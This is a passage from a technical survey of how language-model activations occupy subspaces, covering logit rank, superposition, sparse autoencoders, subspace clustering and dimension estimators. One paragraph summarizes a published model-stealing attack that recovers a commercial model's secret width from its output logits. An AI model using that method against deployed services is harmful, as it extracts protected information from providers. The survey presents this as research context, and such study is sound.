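The author then compared the subspaces of four texts, measuring the overlap between two subspaces as the sum of the squared cosines of their principal angles. Two random subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions overlap by about k₁k₂/4,096, which is 977 for two subspaces of 2,000 dimensions. The measured overlaps matched this formula to within about 1%, as though each text used a random half of the space. This surprised the author, who had expected English texts to share directions for grammar and differ in directions for their topics.

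A larger run used about 1,200 texts that the model had generated without a prompt, most of them mathematical. Even the least-used direction was used in about half the texts, so the author concluded that the model has no directions reserved for one subject. For 1,200 random subspaces, random matrix theory predicts that the number of texts using each direction would be within roughly 35 of the average, but the actual counts ranged from about half the texts to nearly all of them. The subspaces therefore don't look random, and some directions are common to almost every text. The comparison of four texts could easily have missed these directions, because forty directions shared by all texts would raise the expected overlap only from 977 to 987.

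The author described the work as a null result from a few days of fiddling. It covers one model, ranks directions by singular value instead of by their effect on the output, and treats each direction as either used or unused. Short texts also limit the number of dimensions it can detect. The model has 32 layers, so a 50-token text gives at most 1,600 vectors, which can't span more than 1,600 dimensions. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that each subject has its own small subspace, but a proper test would need longer texts, a separate analysis of each layer, and held-out data.

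### Dimensions fixed by the output layer

A language model's logits lie in a subspace whose maximum dimension can be derived without measuring anything. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final activation vector g, of length d, by a matrix U with one row per token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, scores that the model then converts into probabilities. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and d is 4,096, each logit vector has 32,000 entries. But because every logit vector equals Ug, they all lie in the span of U's 4,096 columns, whatever the input.

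*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this bound to find the width of models from their outputs alone. When logit vectors from different prompts are stacked in a matrix, the matrix's rank grows with each new prompt until it reaches the dimension of the subspace. For Pythia 1.4B, the singular values drop sharply at an index of about 2,048, which is the model's width, d. The method also worked on commercial models whose widths were secret, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

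This is a sharp break like the one in the antenna example, which activation spectra usually lack. But we can learn little from it about low-dimensional activations. The measured rank can equal d only if the final activation vectors span all d dimensions, and it was within about two of d for five of the six open models that Carlini and colleagues tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where it was 757 and d is 768. Their test counts every direction that rises above rounding error, however small its variance.

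In image classifiers, the final activations do collapse if training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described this in 2020 and named it neural collapse. The final activation vectors of all images in a class converge on the class mean. With C classes of equal size, the class means also become equally distant from their common centre, and the angles between them become equal. Measured from that centre, the C means sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the others and they span only C − 1 dimensions. With ten classes, the means span nine dimensions however wide the layer is, and any two are about 96 degrees apart.

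A language model can't reproduce this arrangement exactly, because it would need to fit a separate mean for each of tens of thousands of tokens into a space with a few thousand dimensions. The same text can also continue with many different tokens, so contexts in the training data don't each belong to a single class.

### Low rank over longer continuations

The bound on logits applies to one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether something similar holds across all possible continuations of a prompt. They built a matrix with one row for each prompt, or history, and one column for each pair of a possible continuation, or future, and a candidate for the token after it. Each entry is the candidate token's logit given the history followed by the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

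The columns for one future have rank at most d, by the same argument as before. But each additional future can add d dimensions, so with enough futures the architecture puts no useful limit on the matrix's rank. If the matrix still has low rank r, then r numbers summarize everything about a history that matters for the model's predictions. The low rank would be a property of the model's behaviour, and it could hold even if the model's activations filled every dimension.

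Golowich and colleagues used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, mostly from Wikipedia, and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each future. They tested OLMo, Llama and Gemma models, as well as Mamba, which is not a transformer. In each case, the i-th singular value fell roughly as 1/i^α, with α usually slightly above 1/2. α was 0.536 for OLMo 7B and 0.374 for an untrained OLMo 1B, so training produces the faster decay.

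If α is greater than 1/2, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum, and a fixed rank keeps the relative error below any chosen level for a matrix of any size, whereas if α is smaller, the required rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. Golowich and colleagues therefore conclude that trained models have low-rank logit matrices.

However, the fixed rank can be huge when α is this close to the threshold. If a pure power law with α = 0.536 held throughout, capturing 90% of the sum of squares would take about 2,600 components in a matrix with 10,000 rows, and about 40 trillion in a matrix of unlimited size. The real numbers may be lower, because Golowich and colleagues left the largest singular value out of their fit. Squaring the singular values gives variances that fall roughly as 1/i^1.07, close to the law that Stringer and colleagues found in the mouse visual cortex,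 and this spectrum also has no natural cutoff for counting dimensions.

A prediction test gives better evidence that these patterns matter. If the matrix has low rank, the row for one history is approximately a weighted sum of the rows for others. Golowich and colleagues fitted such weights for 50 new Wikipedia prompts, then generated 15 tokens after each prompt using only the weighted sum of the logits that the model produced for the other histories. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's real ones than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. Many of the linear relations between histories also held when the researchers shuffled the tokens of the futures into nonsense.

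They also proved that a model's logit matrix has rank at most r if and only if a simple recurrent network can reproduce the model. This network keeps a list of r numbers and multiplies it by a different matrix after each token. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops the theory further. Real models satisfy the rank condition only approximately, and Golowich and colleagues leave that case open.

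### What compression costs

Projecting activations onto the few components that hold most of their variance can badly damage a model's predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that after GPT-2's third block, 2 of the 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance in the residual stream. Projecting the stream onto the top 8 components, which hold about 95% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity to 3,441. With 64 components, which hold about 99%, it was still 524. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so at 524 the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 524 tokens. GPT-2 normally scores a few dozen on ordinary text.

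Two dimensions can hold 90% of the variance, yet Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of 656 for the same model's residual stream. Effective rank gives small singular values much more weight than variance does, but this can't fully explain the difference, because a spectrum with 90% of its variance in two components has an effective rank of at most about 550. The two studies looked at different layers, and Wang and colleagues discarded vectors of extreme length, which probably explains most of the difference, so either figure alone would be misleading.

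Image models can keep their accuracy with far less of the variance. Garg, Koguchi and colleagues at Apple measured how much of each weight matrix a network's data use in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks* (2024). They replaced a layer's weight matrix M with PMQ, where Q projects the layer's inputs onto their top principal directions and P does the same for its outputs. For each layer, they searched for the smallest subspaces that kept the drop in validation accuracy within a set limit, usually 0.1%. The rank of the resulting PMQ is the layer's utilized rank. In one layer of VGG11, an older image classifier, 200 of 1,024 input dimensions preserved the full accuracy although they held only 80% of the inputs' total squared length.

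For two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the average utilized rank was 35% and 20% of the maximum, although the original matrices looked almost full-rank, at 94% and 81%. Storing the reduced matrices as products of two thinner ones cut the models to 48% and 25% of their original parameter counts. After further training, the smaller of the two lost 0.2 points of accuracy and the larger lost none.

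The utilized rank depends on the model and its training data. DeiT-Tiny, a much smaller vision transformer, used 86% of its available rank on ImageNet. It used 69% when Garg and colleagues used weights trained on a broader set of images and adapted only the final layer to ImageNet. Several VGG networks used 10 to 20 percentage points more on a task with 100 classes than on one with 10. This resembles Gao and Ganguli's argument about the brain, that a simple task can keep the measured dimension low. The dependence on training data also makes it risky to extend the result from image classifiers to language models, whose training text is far more varied.

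### Training a model inside a subspace

Some engineers force a transformer to use a small subspace from the start so that they can train large models on computers connected by ordinary internet links. Each computer holds a few layers, and the activation vectors that pass between computers are too large for such links. A vector in a known k-dimensional subspace, however, can be sent as only k numbers.

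In Subspace Networks, a method described in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), every block's last weight matrix can write only into the same k-dimensional subspace. The residual stream is a running sum, so everything added to the starting embedding lies in that subspace too. The flat-subspace claim is therefore true by design for the residual stream minus its embeddings. When one computer sends the residual stream to another, it subtracts the embedding and transmits k coordinates. The receiving computer has the token's identity, so it can add the embedding back.

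*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used the approach in a public training run of an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards. Compression cut the traffic between stages roughly a hundredfold, and the model ended "within a small margin" of a reference run in a data centre. The run also used asynchronous updates and machines that joined and left partway through, so the final loss doesn't show how much the subspace alone hurt performance.

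Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, are less positive about a single fixed subspace. In their comparisons on smaller models, Subspace Networks lost accuracy sharply as compression increased. They also say that the activations don't strictly stay in the subspace, so removing the projections after training harms the model. Both groups were promoting their own methods, and their models differ greatly in size, so it is hard to settle the disagreement from these results.

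Janson and colleagues instead let each boundary between computers learn its own subspace. In a model with 150 million parameters and d = 1,024, sending 64 coordinates per token increased the loss by about 0.08, which raises perplexity by about 8%. The receiving computer adds a learned offset for the token, and in their formulas these offsets also span only 64 dimensions. The restored vectors therefore occupy at most 128 of the 1,024 dimensions at each boundary. A network can evidently learn to pass its information through a small flat subspace with a modest increase in loss, even though the layers between boundaries can still use the rest of the space.

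An unconstrained model doesn't necessarily do the same, though Janson and colleagues did find low rank in one. After they subtracted the token embeddings, about 250 of the 1,024 dimensions held 99% of the squared length at every boundary. By contrast, in the 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues needed over 90% of the dimensions to capture 99% of the variance in the residual stream. Janson and colleagues' model was small, however, and subtracting the embeddings removes a part of the stream that varies in many directions. Their model had also trained for only 3,000 steps, which may matter because Golowich and colleagues found that OLMo 1B's logit matrix came closest to low rank early in training and then slowly moved away from it.

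The learned subspaces also differed between boundaries, with average principal angles of 53 to 72 degrees. Those at neighbouring boundaries overlapped most. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 1,024-dimensional space are about 72 degrees apart on average. If the learned subspaces had 128 dimensions, one of the sizes Janson and colleagues tested, the pair 72 degrees apart overlapped no more than random subspaces would.

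*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes a similar problem within a layer. The vectors that attention heads use to compare tokens and exchange information have markedly low rank in large trained models, but the paper argues that a fixed subspace can be too restrictive for them. Its method learns the subspace together with the attention weights and rotates it for each chunk of text, so different parts of a document can use different directions.

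## Many sparse directions and many small subspaces

A residual stream with nearly full effective rank doesn't lie near one small subspace, but you can't tell from its rank how many features the network stores in it. A d-dimensional layer with exactly d features in independent directions has full rank, and so does one with 100 times as many. Hänni and colleagues built their 2023 survey around whether activation vectors consist of few features (at most d) or many (at least d). PCA and NMF suit the first case, and sparse autoencoders suit the second.

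### Experiments to decide between few and many

Hänni and colleagues proposed five experiments, which they left for others to run:

- Reset the weights into and out of one layer, keep all other weights fixed, and train again. Then check whether SVD finds the same directions both times, and whether a sparse autoencoder does.
- Do the same, but give the retrained layer more neurons. The features of the narrow layer should reappear among those of the wide one.
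- Train pairs of networks that differ in one layer, where the second network keeps only the m most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. If this filter forces each feature onto its own neuron, the two networks should perform equally well only when there are no more features than neurons.
- Train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations and compare the dictionaries. Alternatively, plant random directions in the dictionary and see whether training switches them off.
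- Train an autoencoder in which fewer than d entries are exempt from the sparsity penalty. Features that are active on most inputs might collect in the exempt entries and rare ones in the others.

Comparisons between two runs are hard to interpret. SVD could fail the first test even when there really are few features, because its directions are unstable if several singular values are nearly equal. A sparse autoencoder could fail the fourth test even when there are many features. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if a concept fills a curve or a small subspace, many sets of directions describe it equally well, so autoencoders with different random starts may learn different ones.

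### Sparse sums that look like noise to PCA

Suppose d is 100 and a network has 1,000 features, each with a random direction. Each feature is active on 0.3% of inputs, independently of the others, so a typical input has about three active features. Describing such an activation vector requires specifying which three features are active and how strong each one is. There are about 166 million possible sets of three, so identifying one takes about 27 bits.

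PCA finds none of this structure. The covariance matrix is a sum of 1,000 random rank-1 matrices, like the sample covariance of 1,000 draws of pure noise. So even with unlimited data, the variances along the principal components follow the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, ranging from 0.47 to 1.73 times their average. The participation ratio is about 91 out of 100. The top component mixes all the features, and its cosine with a typical feature is about 0.13, compared with 0.10 for a random direction.

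Along a feature's own direction, most inputs lie near zero and a few lie far from it. PCA misses this structure because it uses only variances.

### How a network stores more features than dimensions

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022 shows how training can produce such an arrangement. It compresses a list x of feature values into a shorter list h = Wx, then tries to recover the original:

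x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network stores only the most important features, as many as h has dimensions, and drops the rest, as PCA would. This holds however rarely the features are active. With the ReLU, the network stores more features as they become rarer, starting with pairs that point in opposite directions.

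The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can set h = x₁ − x₂ and output ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact, because the ReLU sets the inactive feature's output to zero instead of leaving it negative. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. When each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the average loss is p²/3.

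The alternative is to store the first feature exactly and always guess the average for the second, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 4/7. Sharing reduces the loss from 0.031 to 0.003 at p = 0.1, but quadruples it from 0.083 to 0.333 at p = 1.

When two features share a dimension, the loss from sharing comes only from inputs where both are active. Two features that never occur together can therefore share a dimension without loss, even if each is active half the time. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, thus argue that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. They trained the toy model with 12 dimensions and two groups of 20 features, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The network gave each group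 its own five-dimensional subspace, orthogonal to the other, so features overlapped only with others in their own group.

Mutually exclusive features are common in language. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. If real networks represent these features as the toy model does, they should contain many sparse directions and a smaller number of subspaces that group them.

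### How many features fit into d dimensions

The number of features a layer can hold depends on how later layers read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* considers m features, of which at most k are active on any input, with strengths between −1 and 1. A separate linear probe for each feature must recover its strength to within a fixed error ε. The paper proves that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough.

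The proof assigns each feature a random direction, which also serves as the feature's probe. Every other active feature adds an error proportional to the inner product of the two features' directions. If all these inner products are smaller than ε/k, k active features add a total error of at most ε. Random directions in d dimensions satisfy this once d exceeds about 4k² ln(m)/ε².

For a million features with four active and an error of up to 0.5, that comes to about 3,500 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Squaring the number of features only doubles the dimensions required, but doubling the number of active features quadruples them. With 50 active features, the same guarantee requires about 550,000 dimensions.

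The paper also proves that nearly quadratic growth is unavoidable for any arrangement of directions, random or not. When m is large enough compared with k, any arrangement needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. The proof uses the m × m matrix of each probe's response to each feature. This matrix has rank at most d, and a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. Applying this to every large subset of the features shows that some probe responds to many of the wrong features. At least half of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates k of the features with same-sign responses produces a large error. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probes barely changes the bound.

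Classical results on compressed sensing show that when at most k of m features are active at once, a nonlinear procedure can recover them from on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. Linear readout requires many more dimensions when k is large.

Both bounds for linear probes cover the worst possible input. On a typical input, the interference has mixed signs and mostly cancels. With random directions, 50 active features of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions would change a probe's output by only about √(50/4,096), or 0.11. If occasional errors are acceptable, a network can hold far more features than the bounds guarantee. The bounds don't show that trained networks use this capacity.

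The lower bound also holds when feature directions overlap, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. In the earlier PCA example, the features at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap, but the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both strengths exactly. The direction the network writes for a feature can therefore differ from the direction a probe should read.

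### What a sparse autoencoder optimizes

Sparse autoencoders look for the kind of structure that PCA misses. The version that Hänni and colleagues describe, from work by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, approximates an activation vector a by

ã = ReLU(aW + b)D.

The rows of D are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1, and ReLU(aW + b) gives their strengths. Training minimizes the average of ‖a − ã‖² plus a multiple α of the sum of the strengths. This sum, called the L1 penalty, is used in place of the number of nonzero strengths, which gradient descent can't minimize directly. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and fix the number of nonzero strengths instead.

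Sharkey and colleagues built artificial activations from random directions, and their autoencoder recovered those directions well if they chose the right α and dictionary size. A real network has no known directions to tune these choices against, and their results there were mixed.

If a few active dictionary entries are enough to reconstruct the activations accurately, the activations have a sparse description. But the entries may not be the network's own features, and there may be more or fewer entries than features. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and training can spread one feature over many entries.

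In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) analyze why this splitting happens. Suppose a concept fills a circle of radius 1, like the weekdays but continuous. Two perpendicular directions can reproduce every point on the circle, but the point (0.71, 0.71) needs two strengths that sum to about 1.41. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction, a single strength of 1 is enough, so adding that direction reduces the L1 penalty. They prove that, for inputs spread evenly over a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere, adding any new direction within the subspace that contains the inputs lowers the best achievable loss, as long as the penalty is not too large. The proof does not cover TopK autoencoders.

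A tight limit on active entries also causes splitting. With only one active entry, representing the circle with an error below 0.05 takes 32 directions, or 63 if strengths cannot be negative. With two active entries of either sign, two directions reproduce the circle exactly. In a test with known subspaces, Dalili and Mahdavi cut the number of active entries in a TopK autoencoder from 64 to 32. The number of entries that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647, while the number for a four-dimensional feature stayed near eight.

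A large dictionary is therefore poor evidence that there are many features, since hundreds of its entries might belong to one small subspace. Allowing more entries to be active at once doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 entries on sums of known curved sets in 128 dimensions. A compact group of entries captured each set best when about four entries could be active. With fewer, the entries split the sets into fragments, and with many more, redundant entries became active together.

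Researchers can try to regroup the fragments afterwards. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by clustering dictionary entries with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that similar directions are not always enough to identify a group, so they looked instead for entries that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This works for some curved sets, but they consider it unreliable because many entries respond to more than one thing.

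### A case where few and many are both true

Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment in which a language model stores sparse features for 1,000 animals, one per animal, in a 50-dimensional subspace. The subspace's basis directions represent attributes such as size and furriness, so the elephant direction is a weighted sum of the 50 attribute directions. Some parts of the network read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which the model also uses to represent the size of houses and economies.

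An activation vector in this subspace can be written as a sum of a few animal directions or as a sum of up to 50 attribute directions. Each sum gives the whole vector, so adding them gives twice the vector. A dictionary could contain all 1,050 directions with every strength halved, but then none of the strengths would match the values the network uses.

Neither animals nor attributes give a simple description of the whole network. Describing the activations by animal gives a simple account of how the model looks up facts about elephants, but makes anything that depends on size seem to depend on a thousand animals. Describing them by attribute makes size simple, but turns each animal lookup into a calculation with 50 inputs.

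One objection is that the attributes are the real units, because this model cannot represent an elephant without also assigning it the attributes of elephants. But the animal directions still matter if later layers read them. Activations alone don't determine which directions later layers read, so a researcher would also have to study the weights or intervene. One reason to look for subspaces first is that a researcher can identify the 50-dimensional subspace without choosing between animals and attributes.

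### Sorting points into subspaces

Subspace clustering assumes that each data point lies in one of several small subspaces, and that nobody knows which points belong together. The best-known version, sparse subspace clustering, has three steps:

1. Write each point as a weighted sum of other points, choosing the weights with the smallest total absolute value.
2. Link two points if either has a large weight in the other's sum.
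3. Split the resulting network of links into clusters, and run PCA within each cluster.

This works because a point in a plane is a weighted sum of two other points in that plane, while it usually takes more points from outside the plane to produce it. In the earlier example of points on the three coordinate axes, (2, 0, 0) is twice (1, 0, 0), and no combination of points on the other two axes produces it. The links therefore connect only points on the same axis.

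Saini, Shiao and colleagues (2025) applied subspace clustering to neural network representations in *A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations*. They used the self-expressive weights mainly to compare representations, and found them more sensitive to changes than linear centred kernel alignment, a common similarity score.

Finding a language model's features this way is difficult for two reasons. First, each pair of activation vectors needs a weight, and ten million vectors have 100 trillion pairs. Second, and more importantly, an activation vector is probably a sum of parts from several subspaces. If a network has 1,000 small subspaces and 20 contribute to each input's activation vector, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible combinations. Each combination spans a different, larger subspace, so almost every input would belong to its own cluster.

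### Dividing the whole space at right angles

Huang and Hahn avoid this problem by dividing the activation space instead of the points. Their method, neighbour distance minimization, assumes that the space splits into perpendicular subspaces, each holding one group of mutually exclusive features. Every input's activation has a component in every subspace.

Suppose one group has three feature directions in the horizontal plane and another has two along the vertical axis. The horizontal parts of the activation vectors lie on three lines, and most have a close neighbour. Projections onto a vertical plane mix features from both groups and spread over the whole plane, so neighbours are farther apart. A good division into subspaces therefore makes the distances between neighbours small within each subspace.

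The method has four steps:

1. Start with many small subspaces of equal size.
2. Find the rotation of the space that minimizes the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, added up over all subspaces.
3. Estimate the mutual information between pairs of subspaces, which measures how much one part of an activation vector reveals about another. Merge any pair above a threshold.
4. Continue training and merging until no pair exceeds the threshold.

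In the toy model with two groups of 20 features, the method used only the compressed activations to divide the 12 dimensions into two six-dimensional subspaces. Each subspace depended almost entirely on one group. The method also came close to the true division in toy models with other numbers of groups and features.

Huang and Hahn tested their method on GPT-2 Small using five pieces of information whose role earlier studies had worked out, such as the identity of the previous token. They measured whether intervening on each piece mainly involved one subspace, using a score that is 0 if all subspaces matter equally and approaches 1 if only one does. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of autoencoder entries, at most 0.38 for PCA and 0.21 for a random rotation. They chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the 0.71 is probably somewhat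 inflated.

Some subspaces also had a consistent interpretation. At one layer, different subspaces held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the general topic. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 1,536 dimensions, a 256-dimensional subspace affected the recall of memorized facts, and a 64-dimensional one affected copying from the prompt. Both are much larger than the two-dimensional subspace of the weekday circle. Huang and Hahn started from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions in language models, so their method could not isolate anything smaller. The method also found some small subspaces that they couldn't interpret.

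### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, return to the idea of sorting points, but they use flat regions that need not pass through the origin. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, models an activation vector in region j as

a = μⱼ + Wⱼz + ε,

where μⱼ is the region's centre, the columns of Wⱼ are its local directions, z contains the coordinates along them, and ε is noise. The objective is to make the recorded activations as probable as possible under the whole mixture. Shafran and colleagues trained it as follows:

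1. Run k-means clustering on 4 million activation vectors and use the cluster centres as starting points.
2. Give every region ten random directions.
3. Adjust the centres, directions, noise levels and region frequencies by gradient descent on 100 million vectors.
4. For a new vector, compute the probability of each region and the vector's coordinates within it.

They trained mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres, with local directions for fantasy, television and detective stories. Others covered a single word, such as "National", in different contexts. Mixtures with more regions had a larger share of narrow ones. Larger themes often spanned several regions. Of the 670 regions they checked, 61% had at least one of their three nearest neighbours on the same theme.

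Shafran and colleagues also rated how interpretable the parts of each activation vector were, weighting each part by its length. The interpretable share averaged 96% for the mixture and 29% for sparse autoencoders. These figures are not directly comparable, because a mixture usually splits a vector into a centre and one local offset, while an autoencoder splits it into many entries. The judging also differed, with students assessing whether a vector's local offset placed it among related examples and a language model assessing whether published descriptions of autoencoder entries fitted the text.

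Better evidence comes from a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate a known variable well enough for interventions to work. On tasks about a city's country, language and continent, the mixture beat PCA and sparse autoencoders in both Gemma and Llama. On multiple-choice questions, it beat both methods in Gemma, but in Llama it scored 70.5%, below PCA's 74.3%. Using only the mixture's centres in Gemma barely changed the city results but cut the multiple-choice score from 80% to 39%. So knowing the region was enough for some variables, but others required the local directions.

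The model gives each coordinate its own noise level, so the fitted mixture depends on the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates.

### Autoencoders with groups of directions

Two recent methods keep the sum of a sparse autoencoder but replace its single directions with small groups. In Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, or SASA, the encoder computes several numbers for each group. It keeps the groups whose lists of numbers are longest as vectors, sets the others to zero, and adds up the contributions of those that remain. Training minimizes

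average of ‖a − ã‖² + λ × (sum over groups of ‖DⱼEⱼ‖∗).

Here Eⱼ and Dⱼ are the encoder and decoder matrices of group j, and the last norm is the sum of the singular values of their product. This norm, which robust PCA also uses to favour low rank, encourages a group to use fewer dimensions than its maximum. The objective has no separate penalty for each coordinate within an active group, so it no longer rewards splitting a circle into many directions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if the data consist of one feature spread evenly over a sphere, a large enough group captures the whole feature at the optimum. The proof assumes one active group and a sufficiently small rank penalty, and it doesn't extend to sums of several features.

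The rank penalty worked only partly in a test with known subspaces. It reduced the effective rank of groups that matched one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, but the correct value was 1. Groups that matched eight-dimensional features kept an effective rank of 7.9. A group's rank can therefore be much higher than the dimension of a simple feature.

On GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi used 4,096 groups of up to six directions and kept 20 of the groups active. For each of ten families of concepts, such as weekdays or colours, they selected the group that best detected the family and tested whether its coordinates identified which member was present. The coordinates identified the correct member 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best ordinary autoencoder when it could use six entries. In Mistral 7B, the months formed a complete ring within one group, and in GPT-2, days, months, years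 and seasons occupied separate areas of a single group.

SASA reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately than the ordinary autoencoders did. It recovered 98.7% of the loss, compared with 99.6% or 99.7% for the others, so the remaining increase in loss was three to four times as large. Verbal descriptions also predicted the activity of its groups slightly less well, perhaps because one group can cover several related things.

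Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed a similar family of methods at Goodfire, an interpretability company. These block-sparse featurizers assume that an activation vector is a sum of points from a few small subspaces plus noise. Fel and colleagues assume that each subspace is active with a fixed probability and that, when it is active, every point within a given radius is equally likely. The most probable explanation of an activation vector then minimizes

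½‖a − ã‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

Each active block has the same cost wherever the point lies inside it. The cost λ depends on how noisy the data are and how rarely blocks are active. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues tried three approximations:

- The vanilla version keeps a fixed number of blocks with the largest norms. It closely resembles SASA without the rank penalty.
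- The Grassmannian version also keeps a fixed number, but makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode and decode.
- The group lasso version shortens every block's coordinates by a fixed amount and drops the blocks that reach zero, so the number of active blocks can vary.

All three allow negative coordinates. With a ReLU, a block of two perpendicular directions could reach only a quarter of its plane.

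Fel and colleagues tested block-sparse featurizers on data with known structure. They placed lines, circles, spheres and other shapes in random subspaces and added a few of them together for each data point. Single blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance in the matching shape, close to the 99% that an ideal method achieved. A TopK autoencoder explained about 53%. The published mixture of factor analyzers also failed to recover the shapes, but a version modified to use block sparsity did much better. This test favours block-sparse featurizers because the data followed the additive model they assume. If real activations formed separate regions instead of sums, the published mixture might do better.

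The block-sparse methods described the activations of DINOv3, an image model, more compactly than ordinary autoencoders did. They also led to a new explanation of well-known neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, explain that one block contains the whole range of angles, while individual neurons and autoencoder entries each cover part of it. Some coordinates in the block repeat after a full turn and others after half a turn. The half-turn coordinates would explain why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to its 180-degree rotation.

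### How each method sets the number and size of subspaces

| Method | Number of subspaces | Size of each | Parts used for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimization | Follows from repeated merging | Grows when subspaces merge | All of them |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Chosen in advance, about 1,000 to 32,000 | Fixed at 10 | Usually one region |
| SASA | Chosen in advance, 4,096 for GPT-2 | Up to 6, reduced by a penalty | 20 groups |
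| Block-sparse featurizers | Chosen in advance | Chosen by description length | A few blocks |

Only neighbour distance minimization derives the number of subspaces from the data, and that number still depends on the merging threshold. Its subspaces are perpendicular, so their dimensions must add up to d. The other methods don't have this limit. For example, SASA's 4,096 groups contain 24,576 directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, so groups have to overlap.

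The number of subspaces also depends on whether a method adds parts together or assigns each input to a region. Suppose activations encode a weekday and a month independently, each on its own circle. An additive method needs two blocks of two dimensions each. A mixture with one region for each combination of weekday and month needs 84. It could use fewer, broader regions, but none of them would correspond to the weekday alone.

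The clearest evidence on how many dimensions individual features have comes from vision. Fel and colleagues used 16-dimensional blocks for DINOv3 and found that a block's stable rank rarely exceeded 4. They concluded that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions. Stable rank is normally the total variance divided by the largest variance, so it gives weak directions little weight. A block whose 16 variances were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would have a stable rank of only 3.4, even though more than half of its variance lay outside the first two directions.

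## Curved sets and nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension

The residual stream in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B has an effective rank of about 3,600, out of 4,096 dimensions. Its activation vectors could still form a curved set of low intrinsic dimension. PCA can't show whether they do, because it counts every dimension that the set bends into. Researchers therefore use estimators that compare the distances between neighbouring vectors. For language models, the estimates are usually a few dozen or less, but researchers disagree about what they measure.

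### From distances to a dimension

Suppose points are scattered at random, with even density, along a line, over a surface or through a solid. Doubling the radius of a ball around one point multiplies the number of points inside it by about 2, 4 or 8, respectively. In general, the number of points within radius r grows in proportion to r^D, where D is the intrinsic dimension. This also holds for a curved set, as long as the part inside the ball is nearly flat.

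Let T₁, T₂, … be the distances from one point to its nearest neighbour, its second-nearest and so on. The k-th neighbour lies on the surface of a ball of radius Tₖ, and the other k − 1 lie scattered inside. Each of those is within a fraction u of the radius with probability u^D, and it follows that log(Tₖ/Tᵢ) has an average of 1/D. Inverting the observed average gives the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004:

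D̂ = (k − 1) / [log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)].

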